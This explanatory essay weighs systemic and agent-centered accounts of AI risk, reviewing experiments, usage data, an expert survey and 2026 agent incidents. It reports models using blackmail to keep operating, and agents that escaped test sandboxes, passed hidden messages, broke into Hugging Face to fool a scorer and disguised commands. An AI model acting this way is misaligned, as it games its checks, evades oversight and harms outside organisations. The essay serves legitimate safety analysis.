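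Duvenaud has replied more simply that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. His examples in the 80,000 Hours interview included the First World War and how companies tend to become more bureaucratic. He also described the market for online video, where viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait and its creators know what they are doing, but creators who make longer educational videos lose their audience. Giving every viewer and creator a perfectly loyal AI wouldn't change what the market rewards.

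One of Kulveit's co-authors added, in the discussion of Davidson's post, that cooperation often creates a new dispute over how to divide the gains, with no clearly correct answer. Leaders might also be selfish enough to knowingly accept a bad bargain. For example, a ruler might agree to let an AI do as it pleases after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Rivals who cared more about the future would then face pressure to accept similar terms to keep up.

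Davidson thought this bargain still required misalignment, because otherwise the ruler could hand over to an AI that represented human interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that an AI may do exactly what a ruler wants when the ruler cares only about the next hundred years. The co-author seems to be right about this, but the example depends on nearly all the powerful people being that shortsighted.

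Someone defending the paper against Greenblatt imagined two competing teams, each made up of people and AI. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, team A wins, but its people are no longer in control. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive.

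As with the firms that drop oversight, the result depends on how much B's condition slows it down. If the two teams start out equal and the condition lets A gain on B by only 0.1% a year, A will be just about 11% larger after a century. Greenblatt saw no problem with AI making the decisions as long as people could choose how to spend the profits, and that choice shouldn't slow a firm down much. The paper's defenders expect control to require more than that, such as human meetings that take hours or weeks when AI could simulate one in seconds. The dispute about coordination is therefore partly about how much involvement people need to stay in control, because the more they need, the further they fall behind if they hold out alone.

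### Could partial misalignment last?

The systemic account is most distinctive between two extremes, which is why the ownership example used a diversion of 2% a year. If AI schemes to seize power, the result is an ordinary takeover. If it serves people perfectly, the share people direct stays constant. Davidson doubted that AI would stay between these extremes for long. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while human influence was still declining. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each generation could help align the next. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, they would again be AI seeking power.

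If a repair stopped the diversion after three years, people would still direct 94% of the capital. But it wouldn't return what they had lost, and a repair that took 34 years would come too late to save half.

A third possibility is that AI neither sabotages alignment research nor makes much effort to help. Davidson thought people would probably notice, but he also made the best case he could for the opposite view. In this scenario, about 20 companies sell advanced AI in a world of several rival blocs. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so fewer companies sell truthful ones. People start to believe that AI is entitled to pursue its own projects, even ones they consider worthless, because this justifies what they are already doing. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that keeps more than 99% of the value for its own ends and passes on the rest.

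Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought such large changes were unlikely. One reason was that cultures often change because an older generation dies, which better medicine might prevent. One suggested reply was that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the same would happen to nearly everyone.

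If Kulveit is right about culture, partial misalignment is harder to detect. Davidson expected people with money to keep control of culture because they would decide what to buy. Kulveit answered that culture largely shapes what people want. He noted that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan can influence Elon Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. In the ownership example, the 2% counts as diverted only because the owners would reject how the managers use it. If AI-made culture persuaded the owners to approve, the same money would count as human-directed, and perfectly loyal managers would keep spending it the same way.

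Davidson replied that people would own the AI that makes the culture. Another commenter doubted that a large budget would be decisive, because even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that content might be nearly as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it if they found it more appealing. Duvenaud is less confident that people will want to keep AI aligned with their interests, and in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* he discussed why alignment may become unpopular.

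Partial misalignment could also last if researchers found a way to align AI that made it slower or less capable, because competition might then keep companies from using it. One of the paper's co-authors told Davidson that this was the real objection. It is probably the strongest reply to the hope that AI will solve the problem for us. It explains why competition might fill the world with misaligned AI, but leaves open whether AI that did what its operators wanted would still be dangerous.

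### Could people wait and respond later?

Davidson also thought much of the work on gradual disempowerment could be postponed. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is visible, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful opponents will resist any attempt. Gradual changes give people years to see what is going wrong, and they could use better AI to study it. People would also have a strong reason to act if they were all about to lose everything.

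The argument assumes that people will still be able to act by the time they understand the problem. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people have a lot of influence today but are bad at coordinating globally. He said AI may make coordination much easier, for instance by enforcing agreements that every side can inspect, but human influence may be shrinking at the same time. If these tools arrive while people still have enough influence, people can use them to secure their position, but otherwise the machines may do the coordinating.

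Duvenaud compared people to a monkey living in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government that cared about monkeys could protect the jungle. But if the city grows one house at a time, eventually somebody lives next to the monkey's last piece of land and wants to build on it. He concluded that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination. This also frightened him, because a badly designed global authority could lock in a bad outcome.

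Waiting therefore makes more sense for some work than for other work. Researchers will understand AI-made culture better once there is more of it, so a detailed plan written today could easily be wasted. It makes less sense to postpone a law that gives every citizen a share of AI companies, because passing it requires a government that still has reasons to obey voters. Davidson's argument is about priorities, and he agreed that the problem would be worth attention while it was happening. But he gave no way to tell in advance when people were about to lose the power to respond.

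### What is left of the systemic account?

The claim that all humans would lose influence even if each had loyal AI is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody in these exchanges gave a detailed case in which the last powerful people, advised honestly, couldn't keep the final say. Critch's scenario about boards comes closest, but it requires every board to keep giving up control after its AI has warned it. That could happen if keeping control were expensive and agreements between boards kept failing, but the fact that machines do the work isn't enough reason to expect it.

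Davidson found the argument far more convincing as a claim that most people could lose influence without a plot. A small elite could leave markets and competition alone and keep its own position while everyone else lost theirs, without any member having to break a law. He considered this a different mechanism from a coup, although he expected coups to concentrate power more severely. He also accepted Kulveit's warning that automation would weaken the old limits on harmful cultures.

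Even if misalignment or ambition directly causes a disaster, it matters whether anyone still needs people. A commenter on Davidson's post wrote that fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. Another commenter added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens.

Duvenaud doesn't expect gradual disempowerment to run its full course. He told 80,000 Hours that people's connection to the state will most likely weaken slowly until much of the military has been automated, and that a coup or some other rapid loss of power will then follow. The slow part requires no misaligned AI, and it could leave citizens without soldiers or officials who might refuse to take part in the coup.

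## What have experiments, usage data and expert surveys found?

Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly about whether rivals would keep cutting corners once they saw the danger, and whether customers would choose AI that flatters them over AI that serves them. Researchers can test both questions on a small scale. They have also studied what individual AI systems do when a harmful act would help them finish a task, how much people already let chatbots make judgments for them, and which risks experts worry about most.

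### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end.

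The company that got furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The risk of a setback was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner that had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

These rules determine how much a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race, counting the round payoffs in the same units as the prize:

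| Expected points for one player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At 60% and 90%, this resembles the game with two developers. Both players do better if both are careful, but one Unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival. At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, because two reckless companies do slightly better than two careful ones.

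Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance: that people would choose Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that each person's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. One possible reason for the first result is that the reward for edging ahead once is nearly the same at both risk levels, as the table shows.

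The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onward and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For someone who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis ignores each person's first choice (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly lower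 with each step behind.

These patterns fit the systemic account better than the agent-centered one. If appetite for risk doesn't predict behavior, replacing a bold manager with a cautious one may not change much. But people who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, so the players weren't interchangeable.

The larger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group without rivals, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The setback also hurt only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt people who never chose to race. Han's funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but the paper prominently reports its failed predictions.

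### AI trained to win over an audience

Competition might also change the AI itself, as Hendrycks predicted. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, voters or readers with different life stories, who chose between the versions. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

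El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. They compared each model's messages with those of its untrained version and used another model, GPT-4o, to flag harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
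| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A gain of 5.9 points means that the audience preferred the trained model's message 55.9% of the time. In their abstract, El and Zou describe such gains as increases in sales or vote share. For sales and elections, they also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run.

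The models were instructed to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled from a low base, rising from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also counted as a harm, was far more common from the start and rose by two or three percentage points in each model.

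Success and harm didn't always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers, and Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Misleading pitches and populism still increased by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

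Hendrycks's three conditions leave open which traits will spread. In these experiments, the traits that spread depended on the audience and sometimes included accuracy. His expectation that competition favors deception therefore needs evidence about particular markets.

People also preferred the trained model in the one case El and Zou checked, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received a product that didn't match its description, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice false claims and punish them.

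Both accounts can explain these results. On the systemic account, any company pursuing the same customers would train its AI in much the same way. On the agent-centered account, the researchers misspecified the objective by rewarding approval when they wanted honest persuasion. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the competing messages came from the same model, and El and Zou didn't test a seller that trained its AI to please customers but had no rivals.

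When the researchers tried to train a closed OpenAI model in the same way, OpenAI's service rejected the election material, but they found no comparable block for sales or social media. A developer can therefore refuse some kinds of harmful training, at least when doing so loses it little business.

### Collusion between AI agents

Christiano and Critch debated whether AI systems that each obey their operators could still cause harm together. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier market experiments that come close to testing this. Agents built on language models divided products among themselves or competed less, without being told to. Pierucci and colleagues attribute the collusion to agents successfully pursuing their assigned goals, rather than to a fault in any one agent.

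Testing each agent separately might reveal nothing wrong, as a systemic account predicts. But collusion usually benefits sellers and hurts their customers, so the agents may have served their operators well. The experiments therefore support the claim that obedient AI can leave some people worse off, but not the stronger claim that it can leave everyone worse off.

Pierucci and colleagues don't report how often the agents colluded. They also cite the experiments to support their own proposal, which is to monitor groups of AI agents and make them follow the rules through rewards and penalties, like the penalty for racing in the two-developer game.

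### Single systems with unintended aims

An older experiment with a video game called CoinRun, which Pierucci and colleagues also describe, is a clear case of misgeneralization. Researchers trained an AI on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and still went to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles on the way. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had looked like the same aim in training, as in the case of the tax office that scored its AI on fairness.

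More recent tests simulate insider threats in a workplace where language models can take actions. Models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 often used deception, coercion or blackmail when this helped them reach a goal or keep operating. Some took actions that would have killed a person in a real situation. Models did this even when their output acknowledged that they were violating a policy.

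This is evidence for the agent-centered account, particularly for Soares's point that an AI can understand an instruction and still not follow it. But it doesn't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary work, because the simulations put the models in a situation where a harmful act was useful. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

Another team asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they followed a stable ranking, and were more opposed to changes in their values. Some answers placed the model's own well-being above that of people. If AI systems have such stable preferences, Gao and Wolitzky's question about how far training carries over becomes more important. But questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than actions, and Pierucci and colleagues also cite a review, from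 before the incidents of 2026, that found no clear example of an AI system fully and intentionally seeking power.

None of these tests involved a captured AI system, so the results say little about the coups that worry Forethought.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence partly because they let AI do their thinking. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The others are David Duvenaud, who co-wrote Kulveit's paper, and Raymond Douglas of ACS Research.

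They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, push her to rank jobs above wildlife against her own values, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

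Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. People who use satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on what they care about. Asking for advice doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of those three results.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning that a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe:

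- **Severe potential to distort reality** appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The AI might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, for example.
- **Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions** was rarer, but each type still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Some users asked the AI to decide whether their partner was a bad person, or sent romantic messages that it had written word for word.
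- **Severe vulnerability**, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300. The researchers treated this as something that could make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

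In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Most of the first group still held the belief. The second group often regretted a message they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because many people who regret taking an AI's advice never go back and tell it. But when rates are this low, false alarms matter too. If the rating model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would add 0.05 percentage points, about as much as the whole estimate for false beliefs that people acted on. In the researchers' own check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that includes cases where one rating was "moderate" and the other "severe".

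Sharma and colleagues looked separately at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased over that period, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This trend is harder to interpret because the people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers don't claim the new models caused the increase.

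The ratings may matter more to the dispute between the two accounts. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. An AI model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. A company that trains its AI to please users could therefore unintentionally produce more of this behavior, and a competitor that refused to train this way might get worse ratings.

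That resembles one step in Davidson's pessimistic scenario, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may simply want to defer. A thumbs-up during a conversation also doesn't show what the same person would choose after thinking about it for a month.

### Why this is not yet a society's loss of control

Someone who lets a chatbot make her romantic decisions has given up some judgment, but she can close the program or ask a friend, and the government still needs her taxes and has to count her vote. A citizen of the imagined country could understand everything and act on her values while the ministries ignored her. Sharma and colleagues would not call that citizen situationally disempowered, because their definition doesn't depend on whether the world conforms to a person's values.

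Adding up individual cases doesn't measure systemic risk. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Each could seriously harm the person involved, yet courts, markets and elections might still work as before. A handful of conversations could matter enormously if a minister let AI make decisions for millions of people, but the percentages would count each one the same as a teenager's request for help with a breakup message.

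According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, people would be permanently disempowered only if they transferred important authority to AI, lost meaningful influence as a result, and then lost every realistic way of getting it back. People who delegate to AI may still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, if a benefits office lets AI reject claims but judges regularly overturn the rejections, claimants may suffer, but society hasn't lost control. The danger of losing control is greater if the judges rely on the same AI and nobody remembers how to assess a claim without it.

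Sharma and colleagues suggest a more direct link between individuals and society. People may have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, they could still win the business, and more of the economy's work would drift away from what people want. Many small failures of judgment would then add up to a systemic harm. This is a hypothesis, since the study didn't measure whether users who deferred to AI produced more or won more customers.

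### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of experts on harms too large or too rare to study by experiment. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

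The researchers found participants through a database of experts, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and colleagues' nominations, 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. Nearly half of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only 4% worked at leading AI companies.

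The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. The top category, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy around the world. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming business as usual and another assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

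| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The order of the risks depends on the measure. By average severity, competition and concentrated power were in the top five and misaligned AI was not, which appears to support the systemic account. But misaligned AI and competition had almost the same chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and with pragmatic efforts, misaligned AI was more dangerous than competition.

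The differences are also small. Only 0.05 points separated first from fifth place in average severity, and the margins of error for the chance of catastrophe overlap widely. Experts rated only subjects they said they knew, so the raters differed from risk to risk. For competition, 68 experts said they knew the subject, compared with 125 for misaligned AI. When all the experts could pick three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

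The categories don't match the two accounts well. "Dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm from misaligned systems, so it probably includes some worry about misalignment. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe AI, and the resulting harm might also involve misalignment. "Power centralization" covers both unequal benefits and control over others, whether or not anyone planned it.

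The large drop for competition also needs careful interpretation. The second scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, but the systemic argument is that competition could stop them from doing so. Experts who expected those efforts to work may still have doubted that anyone would make them. One expert thought technical measures would do little about power centralization because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

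The study is an even weaker test of gradual disempowerment, because it looked only five years ahead and the process might take decades. The closest category, loss of human agency, wasn't among the five most severe risks, but the researchers acknowledge that their severity scale may make sudden disasters easier to imagine than slow social changes. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The percentages describe what this group believed in late 2025 and can't establish how likely any outcome is.

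### What these studies have not measured

None of these researchers followed a real institution over several years as AI took over its work. The simulated companies in the race had no employees or voters. El and Zou's audience could choose a message but couldn't earn a wage, pay taxes or elect a government. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, so they couldn't track how one person's reliance on AI changed from month to month.

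Kulveit's argument depends most on the claim that an institution treats people worse once it no longer needs them, and evidence for this claim is missing. Worse treatment after automation wouldn't be enough to show it. If a tax office replaced half its clerks with AI and wrongly rejected twice as many appeals five years later, the cause could be the drift Kulveit describes, in which the office stops caring about taxpayers because their complaints no longer threaten its revenue. But it could also be faulty software or a new government's budget cuts.

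To tell them apart, researchers would need records from before the change, a similar office that kept its clerks, and evidence of whether officials could still correct the problem if they wanted to. Even then, a single tax office would be a limited test, because the state around it would still depend on human workers and taxpayers. The oil states that Drago and Laine discuss have a similar limitation.

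The evidence for the main agent-centered claims also has gaps, since a simulated act of blackmail is far from a takeover. These studies also didn't test whether rival leaders with truthful AI advisers would reach an agreement, although Davidson's optimism depends on their doing so. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with volunteers, but the stakes would be low. People who can lose only a few points may cooperate more readily, or race more recklessly, than leaders who could lose a country.

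## How well does each account explain the events of 2026?

Two sets of events in 2026 tested the accounts with higher stakes than an experiment. While developers were testing AI agents, the agents broke into other organizations' computers. The developers then had to decide whether to slow down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before releasing its models, OpenAI tests how well they can hack. One test, ExploitGym, gives an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use the weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet. But the sandboxes all had access to a shared service that let agents install software.

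According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training started using a service in May to leave each other notes. In the first note, an agent asked for a file it couldn't reach. By the end of the month, agents had found a way onto the internet through the service, and in early July they overloaded it until it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

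A day later the agents had a new message board, this time with messages hidden in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords and access keys leaked online, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on dozens of its servers and copy some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

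METR found that the agents already had the answers to the test before they attacked Hugging Face, although early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), assumed that the answers were what they wanted. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and had earlier argued with Kulveit about gradual disempowerment, reported that the agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

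### What the agents had learned

The agent-centered account explains much of this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, an internal research model. During the run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced this behavior. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks these began as a side effect of other training that taught agents to work in teams. If so, they are a case of misgeneralization, as in the CoinRun experiment.

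The test itself made the problem worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were impossible, which ExploitGym's designers hadn't intended. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually run out of legitimate approaches.

Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then continued because it might lead to a solution. This is close to Soares's example of an AI that knew what its users wanted and did something else. Other agents refused. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the training produced a strong tendency, but agents in similar situations could act differently.

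Christiano considers the incident very close to an attempted takeover. The summary published with his lectures says that it followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt but lacked two main escalations: seeing humans as obstacles to overcome and wanting to take over completely. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quoted his warning that future agents might treat people as "another obstacle". In the podcast interview that thezvi paraphrased, Christiano imagined the same incident with a model several generations ahead, which he called GPT-10. In that scenario, a company might not be able to afford to undo the damage by the time it discovered that the model controlled its computers.

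The comparison is convincing about methods, because stealing passwords, recruiting helpers and hiding evidence would all be useful in a takeover, and these agents did all three without anyone telling them to. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised the command it was running as a different one, though only on a small scale.

The agent-centered account is much less convincing about goals. The two escalations that did not happen make up most of the difference between a takeover and an elaborate way of cheating on a test, and nothing in the reports shows that they would have come next. Christiano himself told BetaKit that this and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms".

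### Did the agents have aims of their own?

Some skeptics think this way of talking is a mistake. Writing in Breakthrough Journal, two authors who say they have no special knowledge of AI see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and a nearly unlimited computing budget in a poorly secured sandbox, with its usual safeguards switched off. In the authors' view, the agents repeated what had worked before, using methods that human hackers have used for decades.

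But that explanation is nearly the same as OpenAI's, and Christiano could accept most of it. In the agent-centered sense, an agent can have an aim without volition, and hundreds of agents had one when they worked for days to fool a scorer.

The skeptics also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both for a model that helps someone make a bioweapon and for one that ignores its instructions. The complaint about loose usage is fair, but these agents plainly didn't do what OpenAI intended.

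The agents also seem to have been doing more than trying to finish their assigned tasks. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that planted tripwires to gather information about the scorer for the other agents, although this could end their own run. One reasoned that a sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already close to zero. The article warns against reading loyalty into this, and an AI trained on human writing may just have picked up how people in a team talk. Still, an agent that gives up its own score to help the group is no longer doing the task its developer set.

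The main disagreement is about what will happen outside tests. The Breakthrough Journal article compares these tests to test flights, in which engineers deliberately push a prototype to its limits, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. An OpenAI measurement supports this view. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

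How reassuring that is depends on how many agents are running. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of breaking into something, so about 200 do. After a hundredfold reduction, the expected number is 2, and if the agents act independently, there is still an 86% chance of at least one break-in. These figures are invented, though METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. The calculation may overstate the resulting harm, because the July agents depended heavily on one another, and the message board might never have grown with so few taking part.

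### What OpenAI missed

An investigator with a systemic view would spend less time on the agents' reasoning and more on the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report includes several points at which somebody could have stopped it:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the first message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
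- **July 5:** After the crash, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. The leaders in charge of the response didn't realize that the message board existed or why it mattered.
- **July 7:** The tests resumed, two days after OpenAI had taken the service offline.

OpenAI had also built a system that reads agents' reasoning and flags dangerous behavior. It was using the system on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI later tried the system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

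The delay could have happened without anyone being reckless, since an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test. The delay left the agents free, and it may also have affected their aims. OpenAI had trained the model behind the July agents while the first message board was open, so a faster response in May might have changed what the model learned. If so, the faulty aims came partly from the organization's slowness, and the two accounts describe the same failure.

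The evidence for commercial haste is weaker. OpenAI had a technical reason to switch off safeguards, which was to find out the most its models could do, and it didn't blame competition in its reports. Like Uber, OpenAI acted only after the harm, making monitoring compulsory for tests like these once its agents had broken into another company. It could probably have done so earlier if it had considered monitoring important enough. Competition could explain the delay, but so could overconfidence.

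Outsiders also know much less about OpenAI's managers than about its agents. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and it acknowledged that worry about discouraging future investigations affected some of its judgments during drafting. Its researchers had six days at OpenAI and transcripts from more than a thousand agents, which they analyzed mostly with AI tools that they said were often unreliable. The agent-centered account is therefore better documented in this case, partly because OpenAI asked outsiders to study the agents.

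Another version of the systemic account focuses on the agents as a group. Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argues that making models well behaved one at a time isn't enough once they work together. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because it hadn't been asked to attack anything there. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Testing each agent separately might have missed the problem.

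### Would changing one thing have prevented it?

For the Hugging Face attack, the result of the counterfactual test depends on what counts as one system.

| One change | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Remove one agent | Small, even for the main organizer |
| Train the model to stop when a task is impossible | Large |
| Run the existing monitoring system on the test | Large, if staff had acted on its alerts |
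| Have the staff on call stop the test on June 27 | Uncertain, because the July agents found a different way out |
| Remove OpenAI's competitors | Unknown |

The first row illustrates Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant well. One agent sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. But many agents were pursuing the same projects before it began organizing them, so others would probably have carried on without it.

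Most of the agents' work, though, came from copies of one model rather than from independent people, and retraining that model would have changed all the copies at once. The attack therefore wasn't structural by Shah and colleagues' strict definition.

As with the Uber crash, the result could be different for many tests over several years. OpenAI now expects staff to pause whatever triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This institutional change should help regardless of who is on duty or which model is running.

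Similar incidents occurred at Anthropic, which disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Competition could explain why the same failure occurred at rival companies, but so could their similar training methods, which reward high scores on difficult tasks. The companies may also all switch off safeguards to measure hacking ability, and that could be the common cause.

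A shared contractor is another possible explanation, but little evidence supports it for the Hugging Face incident. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the contractor Irregular were separate.

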